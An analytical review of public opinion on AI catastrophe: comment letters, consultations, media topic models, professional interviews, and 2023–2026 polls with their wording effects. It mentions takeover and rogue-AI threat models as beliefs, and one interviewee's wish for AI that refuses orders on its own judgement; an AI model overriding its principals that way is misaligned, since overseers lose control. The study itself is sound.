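Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, compared the letters with the finished plan, which the White House released in July 2025. They published their software for cleaning the letters, and used topic modelling and frequency counts to find the main subjects in the plan and in the letters from each group, such as individuals, academics and the private sector. Individuals had strong concerns about how AI affects people's lives, while the other groups were more concerned with how to develop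 it. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development, and gave less weight to individuals' concerns.

This doesn't prove that companies shaped the plan. Officials had asked how to keep America dominant in AI, and companies answered that question, while most individuals raised a problem it left out. The plan might have resembled the companies' letters just as closely if officials had read none of the letters.

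The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the plan with 755 letters from organisations and found some support for this reading. Few of the organisations had asked for action against "woke AI", yet the plan made it a priority. Many had asked for guidance on copyright, a national privacy law, or guardrails on high-risk uses of AI, and the plan contained none of these. So the organisations also got only some of what they wanted, such as investment in data centres, energy and training.

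Comparing the topics in the letters with those in the plan can also make a refusal look like silence. The plan does not mention copyright, but Trump responded to the artists' concern when he announced it, though not as they had hoped. He argued that copyright enforcement should not go so far that it holds back innovation. However, the White House announcement did omit copyright when officials published the letters in April, although nearly every individual had raised it and the announcement listed subjects from chip manufacturing to scientific research.

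### Which letters count as serious

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, had a language model sort the same letters into six worldviews, such as "accelerationist", "safety advocate" and "national security hawk". The model also discarded 485 letters that lacked meaningful policy input. IFP's figure implies that about 8,400 letters from individuals lacked substance. Both teams started with the same 10,068 letters, so they clearly used very different standards for substance.

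One of the discarded letters called AI "a huckster scam". Carvão and colleagues point out that officials could not act on it. But it contains an accusation, which makes it more useful for studying folk theories than another discarded letter that requested data centres in Utah.

The six worldviews come from the team's earlier work on AI governance. None of them fits a writer who thinks greedy executives will ruin everything, but the model still had to give that writer two of the six labels. In an early test, two language models chose the same worldview about 85% of the time, but both could be wrong when they agreed. Carvão and colleagues grouped individuals with universities, trade associations and JPMorgan Chase as "civil society", so we can't learn much about lay people from their results for that group.

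The letter writers were self-selected, so their letters are not the "representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI" that they have been called. If artists heard about the request from other artists, and lorry drivers never heard about it, copyright would dominate the letters however worried the drivers were about their jobs.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) filtered much more heavily in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* because they wanted to know what evidence people bring to regulators. They began with 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests about AI. They removed 10,452 with attachments shorter than two pages, about four-fifths of which came from individuals. They also removed mass campaigns, in which many people send the same text, reasoning that these have little measurable influence on final rules. That left 2,664 comments. Businesses cited less evidence than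 other commenters in comments of the same length, which is some reassurance for anyone worried that industry overwhelms regulators with research.

These filters suit Tran and colleagues' question. But they remove most lay writing before the analysis starts, so someone who reads only the results could think the public had little to say.

### Two letters about danger

One of the shortest letters, the anonymous *Comment on FR Doc # 2025-02305* (2025), is a single sentence. Its writer expects people to use AI as a "responsibility laundering device" by putting an AI system where it can do harm, then blaming the system when it does.

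This is closest to the greed story, since the villains are "bad human actors", but their motive is to escape blame, and the letter does not mention money. The sentence contains an actor, a motive and two steps, which is more than some of the longer texts contain. It does not include a remedy, though an obvious one would be to hold people legally responsible for what their AI systems do. None of the five expert threat models depends on people escaping blame, but it could make most of the threats they describe worse, because a company that does not expect to pay for an accident has less reason to prevent it.

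Davis (2025), writing about human extinction, describes himself as a "mere concerned citizen", a computer programmer who has studied the issue privately, so he counts as lay under the definition used here. He quotes a well-known statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But he is more cautious than A. Nobody is in an entire book. He concedes that a theoretical argument about arbitrarily powerful AI gives us little information about how we would get there, and that it is hard to say when the threat will arrive or what the best policy would be.

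Both letters are unusual, because most individuals wrote about copyright. But they show that the collection contains causal explanations that a table of topics would omit.

### Consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares how three governments asked the public about AI. Its American case is a 2024 consultation by a Commerce Department agency on AI models whose weights anyone can download.

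| | Australia, 2023 | Colombia, 2024 | United States, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | A national AI roadmap | Openly available model weights |
| Open for | Two months | Just over a week | About five weeks |
| Submissions | 510, of which 447 public | 73 | 326 |
| From individuals | 36% of the public ones | 1%; most came from academics | 74% |
| What officials did next | Published a response and set up a temporary expert group | Published the final roadmap six days after closing | Published a report that did not explain what commenters had written |

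Aaronson and Moreno conclude that no government was truly responsive. This seems right for Colombia. The ministry told them that it had analysed the comments carefully and used them to improve the roadmap, but it kept the draft's structure and content in the final version and pointed out no changes. In the United States, the official in charge said in a speech on 21 March, six days before the comment period closed, that his agency had "listened to concerns".

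The verdict is harsher on Australia than the evidence supports. The government held roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants. Its published response took up points from particular submissions, including one by an anonymous individual, and linked the public's concerns to specific measures. The public did not get to make the decisions, but governments rarely promise that in a consultation.

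Aaronson and Moreno also object that less than 1% of each population took part. But if 1% of Americans had written, there would have been more than three million letters, which no agency could read with care. Their complaint about who took part is stronger, because none of the governments did much to reach people who didn't already follow AI policy. The American agency also asked 9 major questions with 52 sub-questions, which confused some people who tried to answer.

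The question also affects who answers. In 2024 the American agency asked about open models, and many anonymous writers argued strongly for open-source AI. A year later, a broader request brought in thousands of letters about copyright. Most submissions came from individuals both times, but someone who took each set as "what the public thinks about AI" would have drawn different conclusions from the two.

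An agency may reply carefully to a public comment and still leave its rule unchanged. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 US federal rules in which roughly two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

Governments have also begun to use AI to read what people send them. According to BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, individuals made up 83% of respondents to a Canadian consultation, and officials used language models, with human oversight, to summarise the answers. Mahajan, in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI mediated public consultation*, measured how closely the official summaries matched the meaning of submissions on two of the consultation's topics. On average the summaries matched better than random text of the same length, but whether the difference was statistically significant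 depended on the software used to compare meanings. The match was weakest for criticism of educational technology and for distrust of technology and oversight. Distrust of the people in charge is central to the greed story, so summaries like these could make what people wrote seem milder to officials than it was.

### Newspapers and Twitter

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1.39 million tweets from 2018 to April 2023. They used only the text in each article within two sentences of a term such as "chatbot" or "artificial intelligence", which averaged 84 words.

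Their topic model first turns each word into a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for words that appear in similar contexts. It then looks for a set of building blocks, called discourse atoms, from which it can reconstruct all the words. The researchers identify each atom by the words nearest to it. Older models usually become incoherent beyond 10 or 20 topics, but this one can handle 100 or 200, enough for less common subjects to get their own topics.

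The table gives the topics closest to lay stories of AI danger. Anthis and colleagues chose the names.

| Topic | Source | Nearest words |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Twitter | take over, destroy, utopia, singularity, wipe out |
| Dystopia | News | dystopian future, sciencefiction, scifi, dystopian, science fiction |
| Job replacement | News | beings, machines, replace, work alongside, displacing |
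| Job replacement | Twitter | displace, displaced, lose their, wages, being replaced |
| X-risk campaigns | News | campaign to stop, our everyday, doomsday, originally appeared, autonomous weapons |

The replacement story appears clearly, mostly as lost jobs. "Take over" and "wipe out" are close to it too, but they share a topic with "utopia", so the same tweets or similar ones may have been hopeful. The five terms in the dystopia topic mostly just refer to science fiction, so an article in it might warn of disaster, review a film, or complain that people get their ideas about AI from films. "Originally appeared" is probably a newspaper's note about a reprinted article. Its topic seems to be largely about weapons, which fits misuse better than extinction.

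The published selection has no topic for greed or for humans merging with machines. It does include companies, technology leaders and venture capital, and a story about greed would presumably combine one of these with a topic such as fear. Anthis and colleagues describe topics as building blocks that people combine to suit their purposes, so a critic and an entrepreneur can both write about computer chips and mean opposite things. Because this is only a selection, the missing topics are weak evidence that people weren't telling those stories.

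### Three debates among AI professionals

To understand the topics better, Anthis and colleagues held 57 interviews, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with people they found through AI events on LinkedIn. All of them worked in AI, so the interviews are evidence about professionals, not the lay public.

Anthis and colleagues found three debates in the interviews and texts. The first, over method, is whether experts should build AI from explicit rules or let it learn from huge amounts of data. This debate overlaps with the dispute about design and emergence that Koçak and colleagues found among podcast guests, because a system that learns from data can surprise its makers. The second, over mind, is whether an AI system is a tool or something more like a coworker. The third, over morality, is whether to slow AI development down or speed it up.

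These debates correspond fairly well to parts of a threat model. Someone who sees AI as a tool will look for a human culprit, while someone who sees it as a coworker can imagine the AI itself as the actor. People can support slowing down as a remedy whatever they think the danger is.

Some of the professionals sounded much like lay writers. Deepak, a data scientist, compared the AI industry with colonial Britain, which bought cheap cotton from India and sold it back as finished goods. He feared that a few companies or countries could now manipulate the whole world. When Sergio hears words like "catastrophic", he said, "I switch off completely". Raymond wanted AI systems that were smart enough to refuse a harmful order. This would be a remedy for misuse and perhaps for coups, but people would have to trust the system's judgement about when to disobey.

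Simon, who sold AI customer-service tools, described AI systems as "bits on bits on bits", built up by so many people that nobody is fully accountable. The anonymous letter writer who wrote about laundering responsibility thinks bad people will deliberately exploit this confusion over accountability. In Simon's account, the confusion arises without anyone intending it, so catching the bad people would not remove it.

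Anthis and colleagues also suggest that warnings can backfire as they spread. People may repeat the claim that "superintelligence is coming" without the call for strict regulation that came with it, and investors find that claim exciting. Their example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known campaigners for slowing AI down, was critical in the decision to start the company. The researchers did not measure how often this happens.

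### Who is missing

The Twitter figures cover only verified accounts, which Anthis and colleagues chose because they more often belonged to real people and organisations. Before April 2023, many of those accounts belonged to journalists, companies and public figures. The researchers also tried unverified accounts and found similar topics with more noise. But the data leave out commenters on Reddit and YouTube, where someone with a theory about AI and no audience might well post it. The tweets end less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, so they show little of how people have written about AI since they began using it themselves.

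Better software could recover some of what topic models lose. The method Koçak and colleagues used to extract arguments from podcasts would suit lay books and long posts, but a one-line letter often has no chain of reasoning to extract.

Software cannot recover the views of people who never wrote anything. *From tools to thieves* (2025) instead asked a nationally representative sample of more than 12,000 Americans for a metaphor for AI, so it included people who would never have written to the White House about AI.

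## What polls show, and how the wording changes the answer

Polls reach people who would never write to a government or post about AI, but pollsters usually supply both the questions and the possible answers. Several American pollsters asked about the dangers of AI in September 2026. Across these and earlier polls, the share of the public who believe in an AI catastrophe ranges from under a tenth to nearly three-quarters, and much of that range comes from the wording.

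### The polls of September 2026

On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He also accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Within days Dario Amodei called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he thought China would gain an advantage.

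From 13 to 15 September, the firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for the news outlet Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, for a total of 63%. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented this total as a measure of fear in its headline, and Landymore's headline even used the word "terrified". But the question was about the size of the risk, and people can call a risk moderate without being afraid of it. Leaving out those who chose "moderate" would cut the figure to 37%.

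CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) followed on 18 September. Most Americans in its poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though they were optimistic about scientific advances.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported the highest figure on 30 September. When asked about the possibility that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% were somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. The poll found that 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

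*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, conducted on 24–28 September. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos poll, which found that most voters also wanted new regulations.

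Pollsters publish a margin of error with results like these. For a simple random sample of n people it is at most about

0.98 ÷ √n,

which gives 2.2 percentage points for Politico's 2,064 respondents, the margin that Public First reported. In May CBS News (2026) and YouGov also interviewed exactly 2,064 adults but gave a margin of 2.7 points. The extra half-point probably allows for weighting, in which pollsters count some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), whose interviewers phone people at random, did make such an allowance in a May survey. It reported 3.4 points for 1,316 adults, where the simple formula gives 2.7.

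These margins of error reflect only chance differences in who was sampled, not the wording of the question, which can change a result by 30 points or more.

### Did the warnings change opinion?

In October 2025, Yahoo and YouGov asked Americans how likely various outcomes were. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity". Eleven months later, Politico reported a figure of 63%.

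The two figures aren't comparable, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in five could reasonably call that a moderate risk but not a likely event. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a third poll, which surveyed 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In that poll, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. If all three polls had measured the same belief, the share of people holding it would have halved in eight months and then more than doubled in less than four, so it is more plausible that the questions differed.

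A question that one pollster repeats is a better test. Quinnipiac has asked several times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026 55% expected more harm, which Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported as an increase of 11 points since April 2025. In late September the figure was 53%. Suppose each poll had a margin of 3.4 points. The margin for the difference between two of them is then

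√(3.4² + 3.4²) ≈ 4.8 points,

so the earlier rise is too large to be luck but the later fall of two points could easily be.

Americans had become more negative about AI before Coxon resigned. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%, and the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI from 69% to 74%. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes towards AI had worsened after improving for two years, especially among young adults. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 30% of Americans described themselves as angry in August, up from 19% in late 2024, and half described themselves as worried.

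Pew Research Center (2026) found little change over the same period. It asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share answering "more concerned" went from 50% in June 2025 to 52% in June 2026, and the share answering "equally" stayed at 37% or 38%. Pew's middle option may explain part of the difference from Quinnipiac, which offers only more good or more harm. Someone whose mild hope turns into mild doubt can keep answering "equally" to Pew, but would switch from "more good" to "more harm" in Quinnipiac's poll.

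The September warnings could still have affected beliefs about extinction in particular, since people can change their minds about extinction without changing their minds about their daily lives. Quinnipiac's own figures for concern don't show a decline either, because the questions were different. Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026) reports that 80% of the 1,397 adults in the March poll were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general. The 73% in September was for concern about human survival.

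### "Concerned", "likely" and "most likely cause"

In April 2023 the think tank Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults, partly to check a YouGov poll in which 46% said they were concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that "concerned" can mean at least three things: that the outcome is probable, that it would be terrible, or that the person feels anxious about it. Since nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible, people who consider it very improbable can still say they are concerned.

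A woman might think AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity this century and nuclear war a 10% chance. She could tell one pollster that she is very concerned about AI, tell another that extinction from AI is unlikely, and choose nuclear war when a third asks for the most likely cause of human extinction. If everyone in the country agreed with her, the pollsters would report that 100% of people are very concerned about AI, 0% think it is likely to cause extinction, and 0% consider it the most likely cause.

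Rethink Priorities asked about worry and likelihood separately. When it asked how much people worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI, 72% said little or not at all, and fewer than 10% said a lot or more. When it asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, only 9% said at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. YouGov set no time limit and found that 44% thought extinction from AI somewhat or very likely, but some of them may have been thinking of the distant future.

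Finally, it asked people to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction from a short list. Nuclear war came first with 42%, a pandemic got 8%, and AI came last with 4%. Someone who thought AI was almost as likely as nuclear war would still have picked nuclear war, so the other 96% didn't necessarily dismiss the danger from AI.

The results differ again when a survey asks for a number. In a separate survey by Rethink Priorities, Americans' most common answer for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. Most people gave a figure well below "likely", but about half gave 15% or more, which is alarmingly high for a risk this severe.

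The way a poll describes AI also matters. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities didn't use that description and found that 48% did. Rethink Priorities suggested that Monmouth's phrase might have led people to imagine a hostile machine, but its own poll also offered a wider choice of answers, so the phrase may not account for the whole gap.

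Some questions are so easy to agree with that we learn little from the answers. In September 2025, Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, and gave building biological or nuclear weapons and blackmailing users as examples. 63% said yes. To say no, a person would have to think such a use close to impossible, just after reading examples that suggested otherwise. Coincidentally, the same share of respondents in Politico's poll saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, a far stronger claim.

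| What people said about AI | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that it could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that it destroys humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 63% |
| Somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 53% |
| Extinction because of AI is likely (registered voters) | Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% |
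| Extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% |
| Extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 9% |
| The single likeliest cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4% |

Opinion may have changed between 2023 and 2026, when these polls were taken. But the last three figures come from the same people in the same month, so a change over time can't explain the differences among them.

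### What comes to mind without a prompt

Every question so far mentioned AI and may have suggested it to people, as a direct question about energy would have done in the early climate interviews. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, used a question that didn't mention AI. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, they asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". After weighting the answers to match the population, they estimated that 9% of British adults would mention AI.

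YouGov had asked the British public a similar question in 2023, but with a list from which people could choose up to three causes.

| Cause | Named without a list, 2024 | Chosen from YouGov's list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Most people named three causes when they had to write their own, but seem to have picked only about two from YouGov's list. We would therefore expect lower figures from the list, and the figures for climate change, pandemics and asteroids were lower. But AI was mentioned nearly twice as often when people chose from the list. Nuclear war was also mentioned more often, but many people who wrote their own answers just wrote "war", which Elsey and Moss counted separately. Three-quarters of people named war or weapons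 of mass destruction in some form.

Elsey and Moss offer two explanations for AI's score. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone suggests it, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, until seeing it on a pollster's list makes it seem like an acceptable answer.

The 2023 American poll slightly supports the idea that people understate their concern for fear of looking silly. Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what percentage of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years. The median guess was 13% and the average was 18%, but only 9% of respondents gave that answer themselves. If people are more candid about others' views than their own, some respondents were hiding what they thought. They may also have guessed badly, which Rethink Priorities could not rule out.

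Britain is not unusual, since about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI without being prompted in a similar exercise by the Existential Risk Observatory, which Elsey and Moss cite.

Even an open question loses information when researchers sort the answers into categories. A language model categorized each British answer, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The AI category included any mention of robots or artificial intelligence. Someone who wrote "nuclear war" because they expected an AI system to start one would have been counted under weapons. There was no category for greed, so someone who thought human greed would wipe us out would probably have been counted under "other".

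These open answers date from before the events of 2026, and people might well name AI more often now. The closest recent evidence is on salience, meaning how readily an issue comes to mind and how much it affects what people do or how they vote. In The Argument's survey of May and June 2026, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

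Voters who expected AI to wipe out humanity seem to have been hardly more likely than other voters to call it a top issue. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without ranking AI highly, so only about 2% did both. That 2% is roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction. Another 4% or so of all voters put AI in their top two issues without expecting extinction, which is roughly 5% of the remaining voters. Both the 7% and the 5% are approximate because the poll figures are rounded.

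A voter who can pick only two issues may choose the cost of living and health care and still care about AI, or may doubt that any politician can do much about it. The title of Jain's article therefore goes too far in saying these voters "don't care". Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives, and Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would change that. The 2023 poll fits their view, since people's daily worry about AI correlated more strongly with expecting it to do general harm than with expecting extinction.

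### Slowing down, stopping and trusting the companies

The September polls gave more consistent results on what to do about AI than on the danger. In Quinnipiac's poll, 91% of adults thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems, including 74% of all adults who thought it "very important". But hardly anyone is against safety in general, and "guardrails" could mean anything from a content filter to a government licence.

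Quinnipiac also asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development". 86% were in favor and 9% were opposed. A question that mentions a drawback is usually better evidence than one that doesn't, but this drawback is weak because most Americans already think AI is developing too fast and would presumably see a delay as a benefit. It would be harder to say yes if the question mentioned higher prices or a Chinese lead, though China might not put many people off. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults considered competing with China highly important, while about 8 in 10 said so about keeping AI under human control.

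People seem to value human control even when it might not improve results. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 81% wanted both AI and a human to read their medical scans and 3% wanted AI alone. One of Quinnipiac's computer scientists noted that people gave these answers about an AI tool that had proved more accurate.

Support for halting AI depends on which alternatives a poll offers. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% preferred to continue for the benefits. About two weeks later, Quinnipiac gave people four options. Only 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Many of Politico's 48% may have wanted a slowdown and chosen a pause as the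 closest option. A campaigner for a pause could therefore accurately cite Politico's poll, while an AI company could cite the seven in ten people in Quinnipiac's who did not choose to stop.

A smaller change of wording made less difference in 2023. YouGov found that 58% to 61% of respondents supported a pause on some AI research, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities found 51% support after it toned down the reference to technology leaders who backed the pause and added that others disagreed. Support was still 60% in a YouGov version that included an opposing view, so adding that view probably explains little of the gap.

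In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who would have to carry out a slowdown. That includes 45% who had no trust in them at all. Only 3% trusted them a lot. These results are consistent with a belief that the leaders are greedy, but Quinnipiac did not ask for reasons, and people might instead think them incompetent, dishonest or too powerful.

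In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Paris Marx's suspicion that companies talk up the danger to impress investors was therefore a minority view, even in a country that distrusts those companies. If both polls are about right, at least 24% of Americans (74% + 50% − 100%) have little trust in AI leaders but think their warnings are sincere. These people may think the leaders are honest about the danger but should not be building the product.

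### People using AI, or AI acting alone

Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans were chosen by 52% and autonomous agents by 33%. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own. The poll question doesn't support "much", because it recorded which danger worried people more but not by how much. Someone who found the two dangers almost equally frightening counted the same as someone who thought rogue AI was nonsense. CBS News found that most Americans worry about AI acting on its own to harm people. Both results can be true, because people can fear rogue AI and still worry more about human misuse.

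Although 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival, at most 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents. So at least 40% were concerned about survival without putting autonomous agents first. A journalist who writes that three-quarters of Americans fear a robot takeover is naming a cause that many of them did not choose.

Most people also don't seem to think that a more intelligent machine will automatically destroy us, as it does in many versions of the replacement story. In the 2023 poll, 67% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people, but only 22% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years. So at least 45% expected superior machines but not extinction within that time, though some of them may have expected extinction later.

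The Yahoo/YouGov poll found a similar pattern. In it, 63% of respondents thought it likely that humans would become unable to control AI, 53% thought AI likely to destroy humanity, and 60% thought it likely to help solve problems such as cancer and climate change. Because the last two figures add up to 113%, at least 13% of respondents must have thought both outcomes likely. These beliefs are compatible, since AI could help solve such problems before destroying humanity, but sorting respondents into optimists and pessimists would hide the overlap.

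Quinnipiac's two options also leave out much of what experts worry about. Misuse and coups fit "humans using AI to do harm" well enough, and misalignment fits "autonomous agents". A race between companies fits neither, because the executives do not mean to harm humanity and the AI becomes dangerous partly through their haste. Gradual disempowerment fits even less well, since neither the people nor the machines set out to do harm. *Driven to Extinction* blames capitalism for a superintelligence that escapes, so either option would leave out half of its theory.

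The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 69.5% of Americans expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes. Such harm can happen without a malicious person or an AI with aims of its own. The survey also found that 51.7% expected valuable unintended outcomes, so many people must have expected both.

The Wisconsin researchers also found that 64.4% thought AI would make it "too difficult to say what is human and what is not". This might reflect belief in the merger story, or it might equally come from people who have read a chatbot's emails or seen a fake video and have never thought about brain implants. The researchers couldn't tell which from the percentage, even with a larger sample.

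Even a well-written closed question can't distinguish a person who has a worked-out theory of AI catastrophe from someone who has just heard of one, because both can tick the same box. Pollsters can offer more causes or ask follow-up questions about the steps leading to catastrophe, but each option they add is an idea that the respondent might not have had. Rethink Priorities worried about collecting "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot about something they have never considered.

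Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, spoke to Ortutay and Sanders for their article on the AP-NORC poll. His main concern was losing his job, and he pictured self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He also brought up *Terminator*, in which robots "came back and killed everybody", and said people relate to it. Of Quinnipiac's two answers, the film fits autonomous AI, but it isn't clear which one fits the trucks. A haulage company that replaces its drivers is using AI to save money, and only Theusch could say whether he counts that as harming humanity.

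## What people say about AI danger in their own words

Open questions, interviews and focus groups come closest to measuring folk theories because people have to supply their own causes and outcomes. For example, a pollster who wanted to know whether Ron Theusch thinks driverless trucks harm humanity could ask him to explain. An interviewer could also ask him what he thinks would happen next.

### Turning answers into percentages

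Researchers summarise thousands of answers by coding them. They read a batch, draw up a list of categories, and mark each answer with every category that fits. Since an answer can fit several categories, the percentages may add up to more than 100. For example, "Companies will fire everyone and then the robots will take over" would count under both job loss and AI takeover. Like a topic model, the coding would not record that the respondent expects the takeover to follow the firings.

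Coders also need a rule about how much to read into an answer. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* counted only what people wrote explicitly. If someone wrote that AI was nothing to worry about, the coders did not count that as denying that AI could cause extinction, though the person probably meant that.

To check that a category is clear, two people can code the same answers separately and compare results. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading when a category is rare. Suppose two coders each mark 5 of 100 answers as blaming greed, but only 2 answers are on both lists. They agree on those 2 and on the 92 that neither marked, which is 94% agreement. But if each had picked 5 answers at random, they would have agreed about 90.5% of the time (0.05² + 0.95²). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

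(94 − 90.5) ÷ (100 − 90.5) ≈ 0.37,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. So 94% agreement can hide a serious dispute about what counts as greed.

The same problem arises when software assigns the categories. In a 2025 study of conversations with its chatbot Claude, Anthropic refined its categories until Claude and human coders agreed more than 80% of the time. Whether 80% is good depends on how common each category is.

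### Why some people reject the extinction warning

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities then recruited 1,101 other Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked whether they agreed and why. It sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into categories.

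| Theme | Share of the 342 | A typical answer, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | AI may do harm, but it won't wipe us out |
| Not yet | 21.6% | Siri can't even take dictation reliably |
| Control | 8.8% | AI does only what people program it to do |
| Benefits | 8.8% | We should embrace AI |
| Not capable | 5.0% | A machine without emotions has no reason to take over |
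| Science fiction | 2.9% | Worried people have watched too many films |
| Not physical | 0.6% | AI has no body |

About half of the people who disagreed said that other problems mattered more or that AI was not a threat yet (36% + 21.6%, minus the 7.9% who gave both reasons). Someone can hold either view and still think AI is dangerous. The statement also encouraged comparisons by naming nuclear war and pandemics, so a person who ranked AI just below nuclear war might have rejected the statement and still supported strict regulation.

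Many people who answered "not yet" seemed to conclude that nobody needed to worry now. Rethink Priorities points out that this conclusion requires further assumptions, for example that AI will not become dangerous soon, or that people will have time to respond when it does. One respondent gave more of a reason, recalling that they had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity and that humanity was still here 39 years later. That is a fair reason to distrust people who predict imminent doom, but it is weak evidence about systems that did not exist in 1984.

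Objections that AI lacks feelings or a body were rare. Only two of the 342 raised the objection about hands that Safahi set out to answer, though more would probably have agreed with it if they had seen it on a list. Still, campaigners who explain at length that AI doesn't need to be conscious to be dangerous are answering an objection that only 1 in 20 of these sceptics raised unprompted.

Younger people were more likely to mention other priorities (43.3% of those below the median age, against 27.8% of those above it). Climate change came up often, which may help explain the gap, but Rethink Priorities had not planned this comparison and recommends checking it in a larger sample. The sample was not nationally representative. A second researcher reviewed and recoded the answers, but Rethink Priorities does not report how often the two researchers agreed. It also warns that people may not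 know why they hold a view and may make up a reason when asked.

### How people think chatbots work

Some of these objections depend on beliefs about how AI works. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analysed focus groups in which lay people discussed AI chatbots. Participants had theories about where chatbots get their knowledge, how they work, what they are like, and what users can expect of them. They formed these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from trying out chatbots, and comparing chatbots to familiar objects. The theories then shaped how they used the chatbots.

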